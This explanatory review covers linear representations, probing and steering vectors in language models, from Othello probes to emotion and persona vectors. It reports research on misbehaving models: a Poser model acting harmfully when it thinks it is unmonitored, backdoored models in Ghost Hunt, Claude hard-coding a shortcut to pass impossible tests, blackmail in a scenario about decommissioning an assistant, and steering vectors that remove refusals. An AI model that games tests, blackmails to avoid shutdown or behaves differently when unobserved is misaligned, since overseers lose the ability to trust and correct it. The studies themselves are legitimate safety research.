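In the cat example, suppose the male-to-female direction is (1,0) and the English-to-French direction is (1,1). Then Σ has rows (2,1) and (1,1), and its inverse has rows (1,−1) and (−1,2). The probe for French against English is (1,1). Adding the probe to h raises the log-odds of French by 2, but it also raises the log-odds of the female word by 1. Multiplying the probe by Σ⁻¹ gives (0,1), and adding that vector instead raises the log-odds of French by 1 without changing gender. The probe therefore differs from the steering vector that changes only language, but the two are equal in coordinates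 where Σ is the identity matrix. In this sense the causal inner product unifies the subspace, measurement and intervention forms.

Park and colleagues found linear directions in Llama 2 7B for concepts including gender, translation, plurality and the relation between countries and capitals, but not for the relation between parts and wholes. Directions for separable concepts were roughly perpendicular under the causal inner product.

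Lee and colleagues object that the theory covers only the vector just before the unembedding, because the derivation depends on the softmax. At earlier layers, attention and MLPs come between the vector and the output. Yet experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. One study of behaviours including truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal found probing and steering most effective at layer 15 of 28. Nobody has yet explained why linear structure is clearer in the middle layers than at the layer the theory covers.

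The evidence from perpendicular directions is also weaker than it looks. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. Angles under the causal inner product are the same as ordinary angles after whitening, which rescales the space so that the unembedding vectors spread out equally in every direction. Satvik Golechha and colleagues found that whitening can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular. This is consistent with the algebra above, because many different matrices G have the same GGᵀ. Mixing the concept directions by any rotation produces a new set that is also perpendicular under the causal inner product, whether or not the new directions mean anything. Perpendicularity is therefore informative only when the directions for meaningful concepts are closer to perpendicular than those for random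 ones.

### Black and white, or mine and yours?

Even with a fixed model and layer, whether a feature appears to be represented as a direction can depend on how the researcher describes it. For example, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's black and white discs. The model learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being told about the board. Non-linear probes could read the state of the board from its activations, but linear probes did poorly, which looked like evidence against the hypothesis.

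In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then trained linear probes on the same network. They labelled each disc as belonging to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours") instead of as black or white.

| Probe | Categories for each square | Accuracy at the first layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
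| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Guessing the most common state of each square at each move is right 61.8% of the time, so the first linear probe for colour was barely better than this. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost the same rise in accuracy for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

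The "black/white" and "mine/yours" descriptions contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but a linear function cannot convert one into the other. Let one number be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let another be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours. The disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1, at (1,1) and (−1,−1), and white when it is −1, at (1,−1) and (−1,1). No straight line separates the first pair of points from the second. The "mine/yours" description is useful to the network because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players.

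Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. In 1,000 test positions, they added vectors in the residual stream to change the network's representation of a disc from the opponent's to the player's own, or the reverse. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edits cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the earlier, more complicated non-linear method, but they worked only when applied at enough layers. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct moves at an earlier layer than it computed the complete board, so the board does not fully explain its moves.

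The result reconciles the hypothesis with this network, but it also shows how researchers can turn many failures into successes by choosing the feature after seeing the activations. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. The neuron is a non-linear representation of distance but a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity.

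### Which angles belong to the model?

The choice of coordinates matters as well as the choice of feature. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) starts from the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Suppose the next step multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix W. If someone changes the earlier weights to produce Ah instead, and replaces W with WA⁻¹, the result is still WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, so the model behaves identically even though its activations are different.

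A steering vector v has to become Av to keep its effect, while a probe w has to become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to keep its readings. Suppose A stretches the second coordinate by a factor of 10, and v and w are both (1,1). The steering vector becomes (1,10) and the probe becomes (1,0.1). The cosine similarity between them falls from 1 to about 0.2, although the model's behaviour and the probe's readings stay the same. A claim that depends on this cosine is therefore about one choice of weights rather than the function they compute.

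Whether such a change is possible depends on the architecture and the part of the model. Ordinary attention uses queries and keys only through their dot products. Any invertible change to the queries therefore leaves the model's behaviour unchanged if the keys undergo the matching inverse change, so lengths and angles among keys have no fixed meaning. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys. These generally rule out changes that mix different pairs, but Yao and colleagues show that each pair can still be rotated and stretched separately, so the angles between keys can still vary. KeyDiff saves memory by removing entries from the key-value cache according to the cosine similarities of their keys, so it can remove different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function.

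Changing the queries and keys in this way does not affect the residual stream. The model's rescaling of the stream also rules out coordinate changes that would alter angles. Llama models, for example, divide each vector by its root mean square before every attention and MLP step. Rotating the whole stream does not change the root mean square, so the weights that read from the stream can undo the rotation. Stretching one coordinate changes the root mean square by different amounts for different vectors, and no fixed matrix can undo that for all of them. Rotations and uniform scaling remain possible, and both preserve cosines. Uniform scaling changes lengths, so the numerical strength of a steering vector means little unless it is compared with the size of the model's normal activations.

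Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, and that its angles are facts about the model people use. But they argue that anyone who attributes those angles to something more general has to show that they reappear in other training runs, and that researchers rarely do.

### What could refute the hypothesis?

Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Most of these papers implicitly rely on the weak hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions. A counterexample cannot refute this hypothesis, because it allows for other features that are not directions. The strong hypothesis can be tested, and the known counterexamples count against it.

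They therefore propose testing the claim only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset. The dataset matters because results can differ widely from one to another. GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, solved 75% of the word analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

Their definition also separates forming a representation from using it. A model has formed a linear representation of a feature if some linear function of the activation vector, plus a constant, predicts the feature on the dataset with an average error below a stated tolerance. It uses the representation if a specified edit to the vector changes the output as a change in the feature should. A probe can establish only that the model has formed a representation, so showing that the model uses it requires an intervention.

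With a tolerance of 1% error on the games that Nanda and colleagues held out, "mine, yours or empty" passes the formation test at the Othello network's later layers, while "black, white or empty" fails at every layer. The edits support the claim about use, but because they changed several layers at once, they do not show whether it holds at any particular layer.

The definition does not specify which features to test or how much error to allow. The test is meaningful only if researchers fix these in advance, because choosing them after seeing the results could make almost any representation count as linear. The definition also does not explain why some features pass and others fail. The best clue comes from Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025), who studied facts in the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B. They found that the same model can represent one kind of fact linearly but not another.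 Relations whose terms often appear together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, had linear representations, but rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives, did not. This is a correlation, and other causes may contribute.

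## How is a direction for a concept or behaviour found?

Even if a model represents a concept as a direction, researchers have to estimate that direction from data. Most methods use a contrast set, which contains texts that have some property (positive examples) and texts that lack it (negative examples). The researcher runs the model on each text and records one activation vector from a chosen layer and token position. A formula then computes a direction from the two groups of vectors. Exceptions include sparse autoencoders, which work without labels, and vectors trained by gradient descent, which need only a desired output.

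### Difference of means

The simplest formula subtracts the average of the negative vectors, μ₋, from the average of the positive vectors, μ₊:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

If the positive vectors are (3,1) and (5,3) and the negative ones are (1,1) and (3,1), the averages are (4,2) and (2,1), so v = (4,2) − (2,1) = (2,1).

Activation Addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, needs only one pair of contrasting examples, while Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) uses many. In the usual kind of pair, both examples contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that displays the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer (Im and Li, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, 2025). CAA records the activations at this letter, the last token, and later adds v at every position while the model generates text (*Creating Steering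 Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026).

Pairing examples helps because both groups then cover the same questions, so the content of those questions cancels in the subtraction. The formula stays the same, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages when every example has a pair. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses matched examples to cancel this shared content when a dataset supplies them, and plain group averages otherwise.

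Pairing also reduces noise. Suppose that activations have a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions and that the true means are 10 apart. With 100 unpaired examples in each group, sampling error adds a random vector of length about 9, and the estimated difference has a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the true one. The similarity rises to 0.96 with 1,000 examples per group and falls to 0.11 with one. Activation Addition can work with one pair because two similar prompts share most of this variation.

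Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the best fixed vector in one sense. It minimises the average squared distance between each negative activation, after the addition of v, and its positive partner. If d is the difference for one pair and m is the average difference, then

average of |d − v|² = average of |d − m|² + |m − v|²

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = m. But the theorem is about distances between activations, and later layers may respond strongly to a small change in one direction and not at all to a large change in another.

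### Logistic probes and discriminant analysis

A logistic probe estimates the probability that an activation vector h came from a positive example:

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The vector w gives the direction, and b sets the threshold between the two groups.

Such a probe easily overfits. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 4,097 or fewer vectors, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on new examples. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of language models' errors on medical questions, shows how much testing on new examples matters. Removing three directions from the activations cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% on the examples used to find those directions.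 When the researchers used half of the data to find the directions and the other half to test them, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

Linear discriminant analysis looks for the direction along which the two means are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups. If activations vary equally in all directions, this has the same direction as the difference of means. Otherwise, it gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little. If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, no other score separates them better, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes. With enough data from such groups, a logistic probe finds the same direction.

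Discriminant analysis needs much more data than the difference of means. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to every diagonal entry. As λ grows, the resulting direction moves towards the difference of means.

### The best direction for reading may not be the best for writing

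Suppose that the two groups' means differ by (2, 1), which is the difference-of-means direction. Within each group, the first coordinate has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. Discriminant analysis divides each entry of the difference by the variance of its coordinate, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). The cosine similarity between the two directions is 5/(√5 × √16.25), or about 0.55.

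To compare the two directions for reading, we divide the gap between the projected means by the standard deviation of the projections. This gives 5/√16.25 ≈ 1.24 for the difference of means and 5/√5 ≈ 2.24 for discriminant analysis. If the projections are normally distributed and the threshold is halfway between the means, the difference of means classifies 73% of examples correctly and discriminant analysis classifies 87% correctly.

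The difference of means works better for writing to the activations. Adding (2,1) to every negative vector moves their mean exactly onto the positive mean, which no multiple of (0.5,4) can do. The closest multiple, about (0.15,1.23), leaves the means 1.86 apart, compared with 2.24 at the start. Adding it still raises the discriminant probe's mean reading by 5, the full gap between the groups' mean readings, so the probe can't be used to detect the remaining difference.

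| Method | Direction | Separation, in standard deviations | Correctly classified | Distance between means after the best edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (2,1) | 1.24 | 73% | 0 |
| Discriminant analysis with λ = 1 | (0.4,0.8) | 1.79 | 81% | 1.34 |
| Discriminant analysis | (0.5,4) | 2.24 | 87% | 1.86 |

Moving the mean does not necessarily change behaviour. If later layers used only the second coordinate, (0.15,1.23) would be the more efficient edit, because it is shorter and changes that coordinate more.

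A logistic probe can end up anywhere between the difference of means and the discriminant direction. Im and Li show that if training starts from zero weights, the first step points approximately along the difference of means. Further training can turn the probe towards the discriminant direction, so the vector depends on when training stops. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), logistic probes and mean differences for compassion had average cosine similarities of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. The similarities for honesty were 0.94 and 0.80. The study attributes the low figure for Qwen to greater overlap between honest and dishonest examples, which makes the probe rotate to improve its accuracy.

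Under the changes of coordinates that Yao and colleagues studied, the difference of means changes as a steering vector must to keep its effect, while the discriminant direction changes as a probe must to keep its readings. The discriminant direction loses this property when λ is added to the covariance, because λ adds equal spread in all directions, and what counts as equal depends on the coordinates.

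*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detection method could also be used for control. It used 16 models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Anthropic had published six questions for building probes that detect such models. Steering along a probe direction built from these questions worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model would not know the trigger.

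### Principal components of paired differences

Zou and colleagues' representation engineering takes the difference d between the two members of each pair, then applies principal component analysis to the differences. The first principal component is the unit vector v that maximises

average of ((d − m)·v)²

where m is the average difference. It is therefore the direction in which the differences vary most, which need not be the direction they have in common.

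If three pairs have the differences (2,1), (2,0) and (2,−1), their average is (2,0). Subtracting it leaves (0,1), (0,0) and (0,−1), so the first principal component is (0,1), perpendicular to the shift that all three pairs share. Without this subtraction, the first component is (1,0), the correct direction. Reversing the signs of a random half of a large set of differences has nearly the same effect as skipping the subtraction, because their average is then close to zero. Neither remedy works if the irrelevant variation is large enough. For the differences (2,3), (2,0) and (2,−3), the first component is (0,1) whether or not the average is subtracted.

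Im and Li point out that if every pair had exactly the same difference, the centred method would not yield a direction. In their multiple-choice tests on a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters, the mean difference beat both principal components and a classifier on all seven behaviours. A principal component also has no inherent sign, so the researcher needs labels to decide which end is positive. The advantage of using principal components is that further components can reveal whether a contrast involves more than one dimension.

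### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns many directions at once from unlabelled activations. It is a small network, separate from the language model, that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

Here f lists the strengths of the features, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Each row of the matrix E reads one feature, and the matching column of D, which usually has length 1, is the vector to add when steering. A typical training objective is to minimise

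|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The penalty λ pushes most strengths to zero. The dictionary can have more directions than the activations have dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis requires. Training uses activations from a large body of text, and someone then has to work out what each direction means.

The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If a feature has a true strength of 3 and nothing else is active, the autoencoder's estimate f minimises (3 − f)² + λf, so f = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the estimate is 2.5. The penalty also favours merging features that often occur together. If "red" and "circle" have perpendicular directions of length 1, the penalty for a red circle is 2λ when it is represented as two features, but about 1.41λ when it is represented by a single "red circle" direction. This helps explain how a dictionary can contain coloured shapes instead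 of separate colours and shapes.

Even a large dictionary may lack the direction a researcher wants. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* lists several such findings. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. Kissane and colleagues ran a chat model on the kind of text that base models learn from and trained autoencoders on its activations. These autoencoders missed the model's direction for refusing requests.

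Feature labels can mislead too. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, collected 10 groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions, and only one feature in each group had a steering effect on a given prompt. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features all seemed to be about blue, but the passages that most strongly activated one of them were not specific to blue. These difficulties may partly explain why *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

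### Training a vector on the output

Researchers can also search directly for a vector that produces the behaviour they want. For a prompt x and a desired continuation y, they keep the model's weights fixed and use gradient descent to find the v that minimises

−log P(y | x, with v added to the activations)

Subramani and colleagues did this to reproduce particular sentences. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports whether a vector trained on one prompt also works on others. The researchers trained some vectors to make a continuation more likely, some to make one less likely, and some to make one continuation more likely and another less likely.

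Their hardest test used a model from the Poser collection that chooses harmful actions when its prompt implies that nobody is monitoring it. They trained each vector on a single prompt for which the model behaved well. Adding the best vector turned 93.4% of the model's harmless choices into harmful ones, and subtracting it turned 83.4% of the harmful choices into harmless ones. The Poser paper reports an earlier attempt using CAA with only the well-behaved prompts, which produced a vector that caused harmful choices whether it was added or subtracted. The percentages above are for the best of several trained vectors, whose quality varied with the training prompt, so a researcher who trains only one should expect weaker results.

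If no target is available, researchers can use a method called MELBO to find vectors that greatly change the activations in later layers. It can reveal behaviours that nobody thought to look for, but it may miss the one a researcher wants. In one experiment, a search through 32 vectors found two that stopped a model from refusing requests.

The main bias of output training is that it rewards any vector that produces the right text, whatever the vector represents. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. The training objective penalised KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another. Hewitt argues that gradient-trained vectors steer better than mean differences while preserving the quality of the text, and sees no reason to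 call mean differences more natural. The four-task direction shows that lengthening a vector can change the kind of response a model gives. But Hewitt searched for a direction with this property, so we can't infer from it how common the property is among directions found in other ways.

### Layer, position, wording, centring and scale

Every method requires a choice of layer. The model may not yet have computed the concept in an early layer, and may already have used it by a late one. Im and Li compared layers and chose layer 13 for all their methods. *Selective Steering* (2026) chooses layers by how well they separate the positive and negative examples. This makes sense for reading a concept, but editing the activations in a layer with good separation can still work poorly. Balcells and colleagues found that later layers sometimes undo an edit.

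What the activations represent depends on the token position where they are recorded. CAA records them at the answer letter, so if the desired answer were always A, the vector would partly represent "A rather than B". Varying the letter of the desired answer from question to question removes this component. Activations recorded at the last token of a question, before any answer, might reflect what the model is about to do, but they cannot reflect the wording of an answer it has not yet written.

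The wording of the contrast determines what the direction could mean. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) compared nine ways of extracting a vector for risk-taking. The contrasts came from instructions to take risks, the model's own decisions, descriptions of risk-related dispositions, or profiles of the "Big Five" personality traits. These are all reasonable ways to define risk-taking, but they don't necessarily give the same direction.

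Synthetic text can be a better source for a direction than examples of a model's real behaviour. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tasked with improving a small Qwen model's mathematics, it found that the model often got stuck in loops, and built a direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, found that this direction worked substantially better than one built from the Qwen model's own outputs. This is probably because the synthetic pairs differed in little besides repetition, while real answers that loop also differ from other answers in length and difficulty.

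Centring means subtracting an average vector from activations before measuring anything. Activations often have a large component in common, which can hide their differences. The vectors (100,2) and (100,−2) have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but subtracting their average, (100,0), changes it to −1. The difference of means removes any common component automatically. Someone who has only positive examples can subtract the average activation on ordinary text, but that text then serves as the negative examples.

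A vector's length matters mainly for writing, when the vector is used to change activations. *Selective Steering* divides the mean difference by its length to get a direction of length 1, which discards the distance between the groups. Im and Li gave their classifier vector a length equal to the standard deviation of the activations along it. In an illustration where the ideal shift was known, this vector pointed roughly the right way but was much too short. A comparison between methods can therefore be unfair unless the researcher chooses the best steering strength for each.

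### What happens when the contrast is confounded?

A contrast is confounded if the positive and negative examples also differ in something other than the intended property. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for politeness. The first coordinate of the activations rises by 1 when a reply is polite, and the second rises by 1 for every 10 extra words. If the polite examples are 30 words longer on average, the difference of means is (1,3). Its cosine similarity with the politeness direction (1,0) is only 0.32, so adding it will mainly make replies longer. Collecting more examples of the same kind won't help, because the estimate will still converge on (1,3).

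Discriminant analysis sometimes reduces the problem. If the within-group variance is 0.25 for the first coordinate and 9 for the second, discriminant analysis gives (4,0.33), which is nearly the politeness direction. But if both variances are 0.25, it gives (4,12), the same direction as (1,3). When length reliably predicts the label, using length improves a classifier's predictions.

The best solution is to match the lengths when building the contrast set. Alternatively, if u is a known direction for the confounding property, the researcher can remove it from v:

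v′ = v − (v·u)u

With v = (1,3) and u = (0,1), removing the component of v along u leaves (1,0). This can also remove part of the concept, if some of it lies along u.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested the effect of confounding on ten concepts, using contrast sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. With these sets, a vector built from centred means had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction with the formula above, using the true topic labels, raised the score to 0.583. The paper's own method, which estimates the unwanted variation without topic labels, scored 0.543 and produced a vector nearly perpendicular to the topic direction.

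Confounds are harder to notice when they come from the model's own errors. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined vectors meant to improve reasoning about whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradiction items, correct answers were almost always "contradiction" and wrong ones "entailment", so contrasting successes with failures mostly captured a preference for one label. Switching to principal components did not help, and accuracy on the entailment items fell to 44.2%. The study's remedy is to test the vector on a different reasoning rule, where a preference for one label would not be mistaken for better reasoning.

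Similarly, the study of medical errors found that its vectors for particular kinds of error were about 88% aligned with a general direction for incorrect versus correct answers. Steering with this shared component lowered performance by 12.1 percentage points.

### Neurons as ready-made directions

All these methods build new directions, but a language model's weights already contain many. In the MLPs of most current models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, each computed from the MLP's input x:

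a = σ(g·x) × (r·x)

Here g and r are lists of weights, and σ is a smooth function similar to a ReLU. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed output vector. If a is negative, the added vector points in the opposite direction, along −w. Each neuron therefore acts as a steering vector that the model applies to itself, with a strength that depends on the context. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all.

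Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In November 2026, Anthropic published two studies that reconsidered this choice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream as well as by what activates them. To interpret the vector a neuron adds, they used the Jacobian lens, which lists the tokens a vector tends to promote. Researchers used the same method to find "spider" in Claude's activations.

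One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it promotes the token "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, they found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

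This is good evidence that neurons' output vectors are interpretable, but it does not mean that each neuron detects one concept. The "John" neuron could help make a model write "John", but it would be a poor detector of religious text.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons for both detection and steering. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of those passages, and the tokens that their output vectors promoted. This required no new training or labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, their output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. Comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of the original also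 helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

Other work from 2026 supports the return to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied in a Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

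inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on lost accuracy to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A complete account of a large model's computation would thus involve far more neurons per token, though this matters less to someone who needs only one useful direction.

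## What can activation vectors reveal about behaviour?

Once researchers have a direction for an emotion or trait, they can track how strongly a model's activations project onto it. Measuring the projection at each token shows where in a text the concept becomes active. Averaging it over each reply can reveal a change in the model's character during a conversation, and comparing its average over a fixed set of prompts before and after training can reveal what the training changed.

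Each of these readings needs its own baseline. For a single token, the baseline is the range of projections on ordinary text at the same layer. Even then, long transcripts produce some high readings by chance. Following 171 directions over 5,000 tokens gives 855,000 readings, so a threshold that ordinary text exceeds once in 10,000 readings would still produce about 85 high readings. For a conversation, researchers have to compare the same position in every turn and use conversations of similar length and topic, in which the model behaves normally, as the baseline. For training, they have to use the same prompts and the same direction before and after, and check that training has not changed what the direction represents.

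A reading that is high compared with its baseline may still be mislabelled, or may reflect a signal that later layers don't use. Researchers can test the label by changing an input's meaning while keeping its wording nearly the same. They can test whether later layers use the signal by editing the activations.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, ran both kinds of test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's production models. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, about 205,000 in all. They recorded the residual stream from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is the average of these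 activations over its 1,200 stories minus the average over all the emotions. The vector for sadness therefore measures sadness relative to other emotions, and a text with a projection of zero onto it may still be emotional.

Some of these vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers found the principal components that explained half the variance in emotionally neutral transcripts and removed those components from every emotion vector. Their main findings also held without this step. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

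To check the labels, the researchers searched a large collection of other documents and found that the passages with the highest projections illustrated the labelled emotions. Multiplying the "desperate" vector by the unembedding matrix showed that it promoted tokens such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". The vectors also responded to 12 prompts that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user who had been unemployed for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice.

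A test that changes only a number in the prompt is more convincing, because it rules out most effects of wording. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The higher dose is life-threatening. Early layers showed no systematic difference between the two versions, but in later layers the projection onto the "terrified" vector was higher for the overdose. The user expresses no fear in either version, so the vector must be responding to the danger.

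An emotion reading can concern either the user or the Assistant, because the vectors mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the current or upcoming phrase. The researchers tested eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a suitable reply. They compared readings at the end of the user's message with readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, and found the two almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11). Readings at the colon predicted those over the first 20 tokens of the reply better than readings at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.87 against 0.59). The researchers found no persistent activity that represented the Assistant's mood, though the model can retrieve earlier emotional information through attention. Averaging readings over a whole conversation could therefore mix the user's emotions with those of the replies.

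To find out whether the model uses these representations, the researchers examined its stated preferences. They had Claude choose between every pair of 64 activities and converted the choices to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities that produced a high "blissful" projection tended to score well (r = 0.71), and those that produced a high "hostile" projection tended to score badly (r = −0.74). The researchers then added emotion vectors at the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised their scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Against a rival with the same original score, an activity would now be chosen about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" vector.

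Across 35 emotion vectors, the original correlations closely predicted the effects of steering (r = 0.85). General disruption of the model would not produce that pattern. But the edits were large, at half the average length of the activations, so smaller natural changes may matter less. The experiment also provides little evidence about individual emotions, because much of the effect could come from the vectors' shared first principal component, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant and explains 26% of their variance.

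The results most important in practice concern misbehaviour. In one experiment, Claude received coding tasks whose tests it could not pass legitimately. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a task that asked for a function to sum a list of numbers in an unrealistically short time. The projection onto the "desperate" vector rose as Claude's attempts failed. Claude then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the general problem. Adding the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat like this more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it do so less often.

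In the other case, a fictional scenario, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to decommission it and is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the emotion representations causally affect how often Claude resorts to blackmail, as well as how often it cheats or is sycophantic. They call such representations "functional emotions" and stress that these patterns do not imply that the model feels anything.

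*Gemotions*, an informal replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, found small effects in the same direction. The model attempted blackmail in 86% of unsteered runs, 89% with "desperate" added, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. Reliably distinguishing 89% from 86% would take about 1,900 runs per condition. The high baseline also leaves little room for an increase, so the scenario is a poor test of whether desperation causes blackmail in Gemma.

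### Traits, training data and character drift

Emotions change from phrase to phrase, while traits such as sycophancy can last for a whole conversation or appear after training. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors to track such traits. Given a trait's name and a short description, a language model writes some instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations on replies produced under the two kinds of instructions. The researchers focused on evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts.

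The projection at the last token of a prompt helped predict how strongly the reply would show the trait. Much of this predictive power came from differences between very different system prompts. Predictions were weaker among prompts of the same type, which matters for monitoring because real changes in behaviour are often subtle.

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to study fine-tuning. When fine-tuning moved a model's activations further along a persona vector, the model tended to show that trait more strongly afterwards. They could estimate the shift before training by comparing the average projection of the training replies on the vector with that of the model's own replies to the same prompts. For example, the training replies in a dataset about crime might have an average projection of 3 on the "evil" vector. If the model's own replies average 2.9, the high projection mostly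 reflects the subject, and training on the data should change little. If they average 1, the data would push the model towards the trait.

In 2026 Christina Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that describes a model's character as a whole. They recorded activations while models played hundreds of roles, and found that the main direction of variation, which they called the Assistant Axis, separated roles resembling the usual helpful assistant from more theatrical or fantastical ones. Models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away in emotionally charged conversations resembling therapy and in discussions about the nature of AI. Models that had drifted were more likely to give harmful replies. A low projection onto the axis can also be harmless, for example when a user has asked the model to play a ghost.

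### The Jacobian lens

A projection can only detect concepts that someone thought to look for. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which found "spider" in Claude's activations, needs no such list of concepts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines a matrix for each layer k:

J(k) = average of ∂h(K,t′)/∂h(k,t)

The average runs over many prompts, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. If U is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, the readout is

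lens(h) = softmax(U norm(J(k)h))

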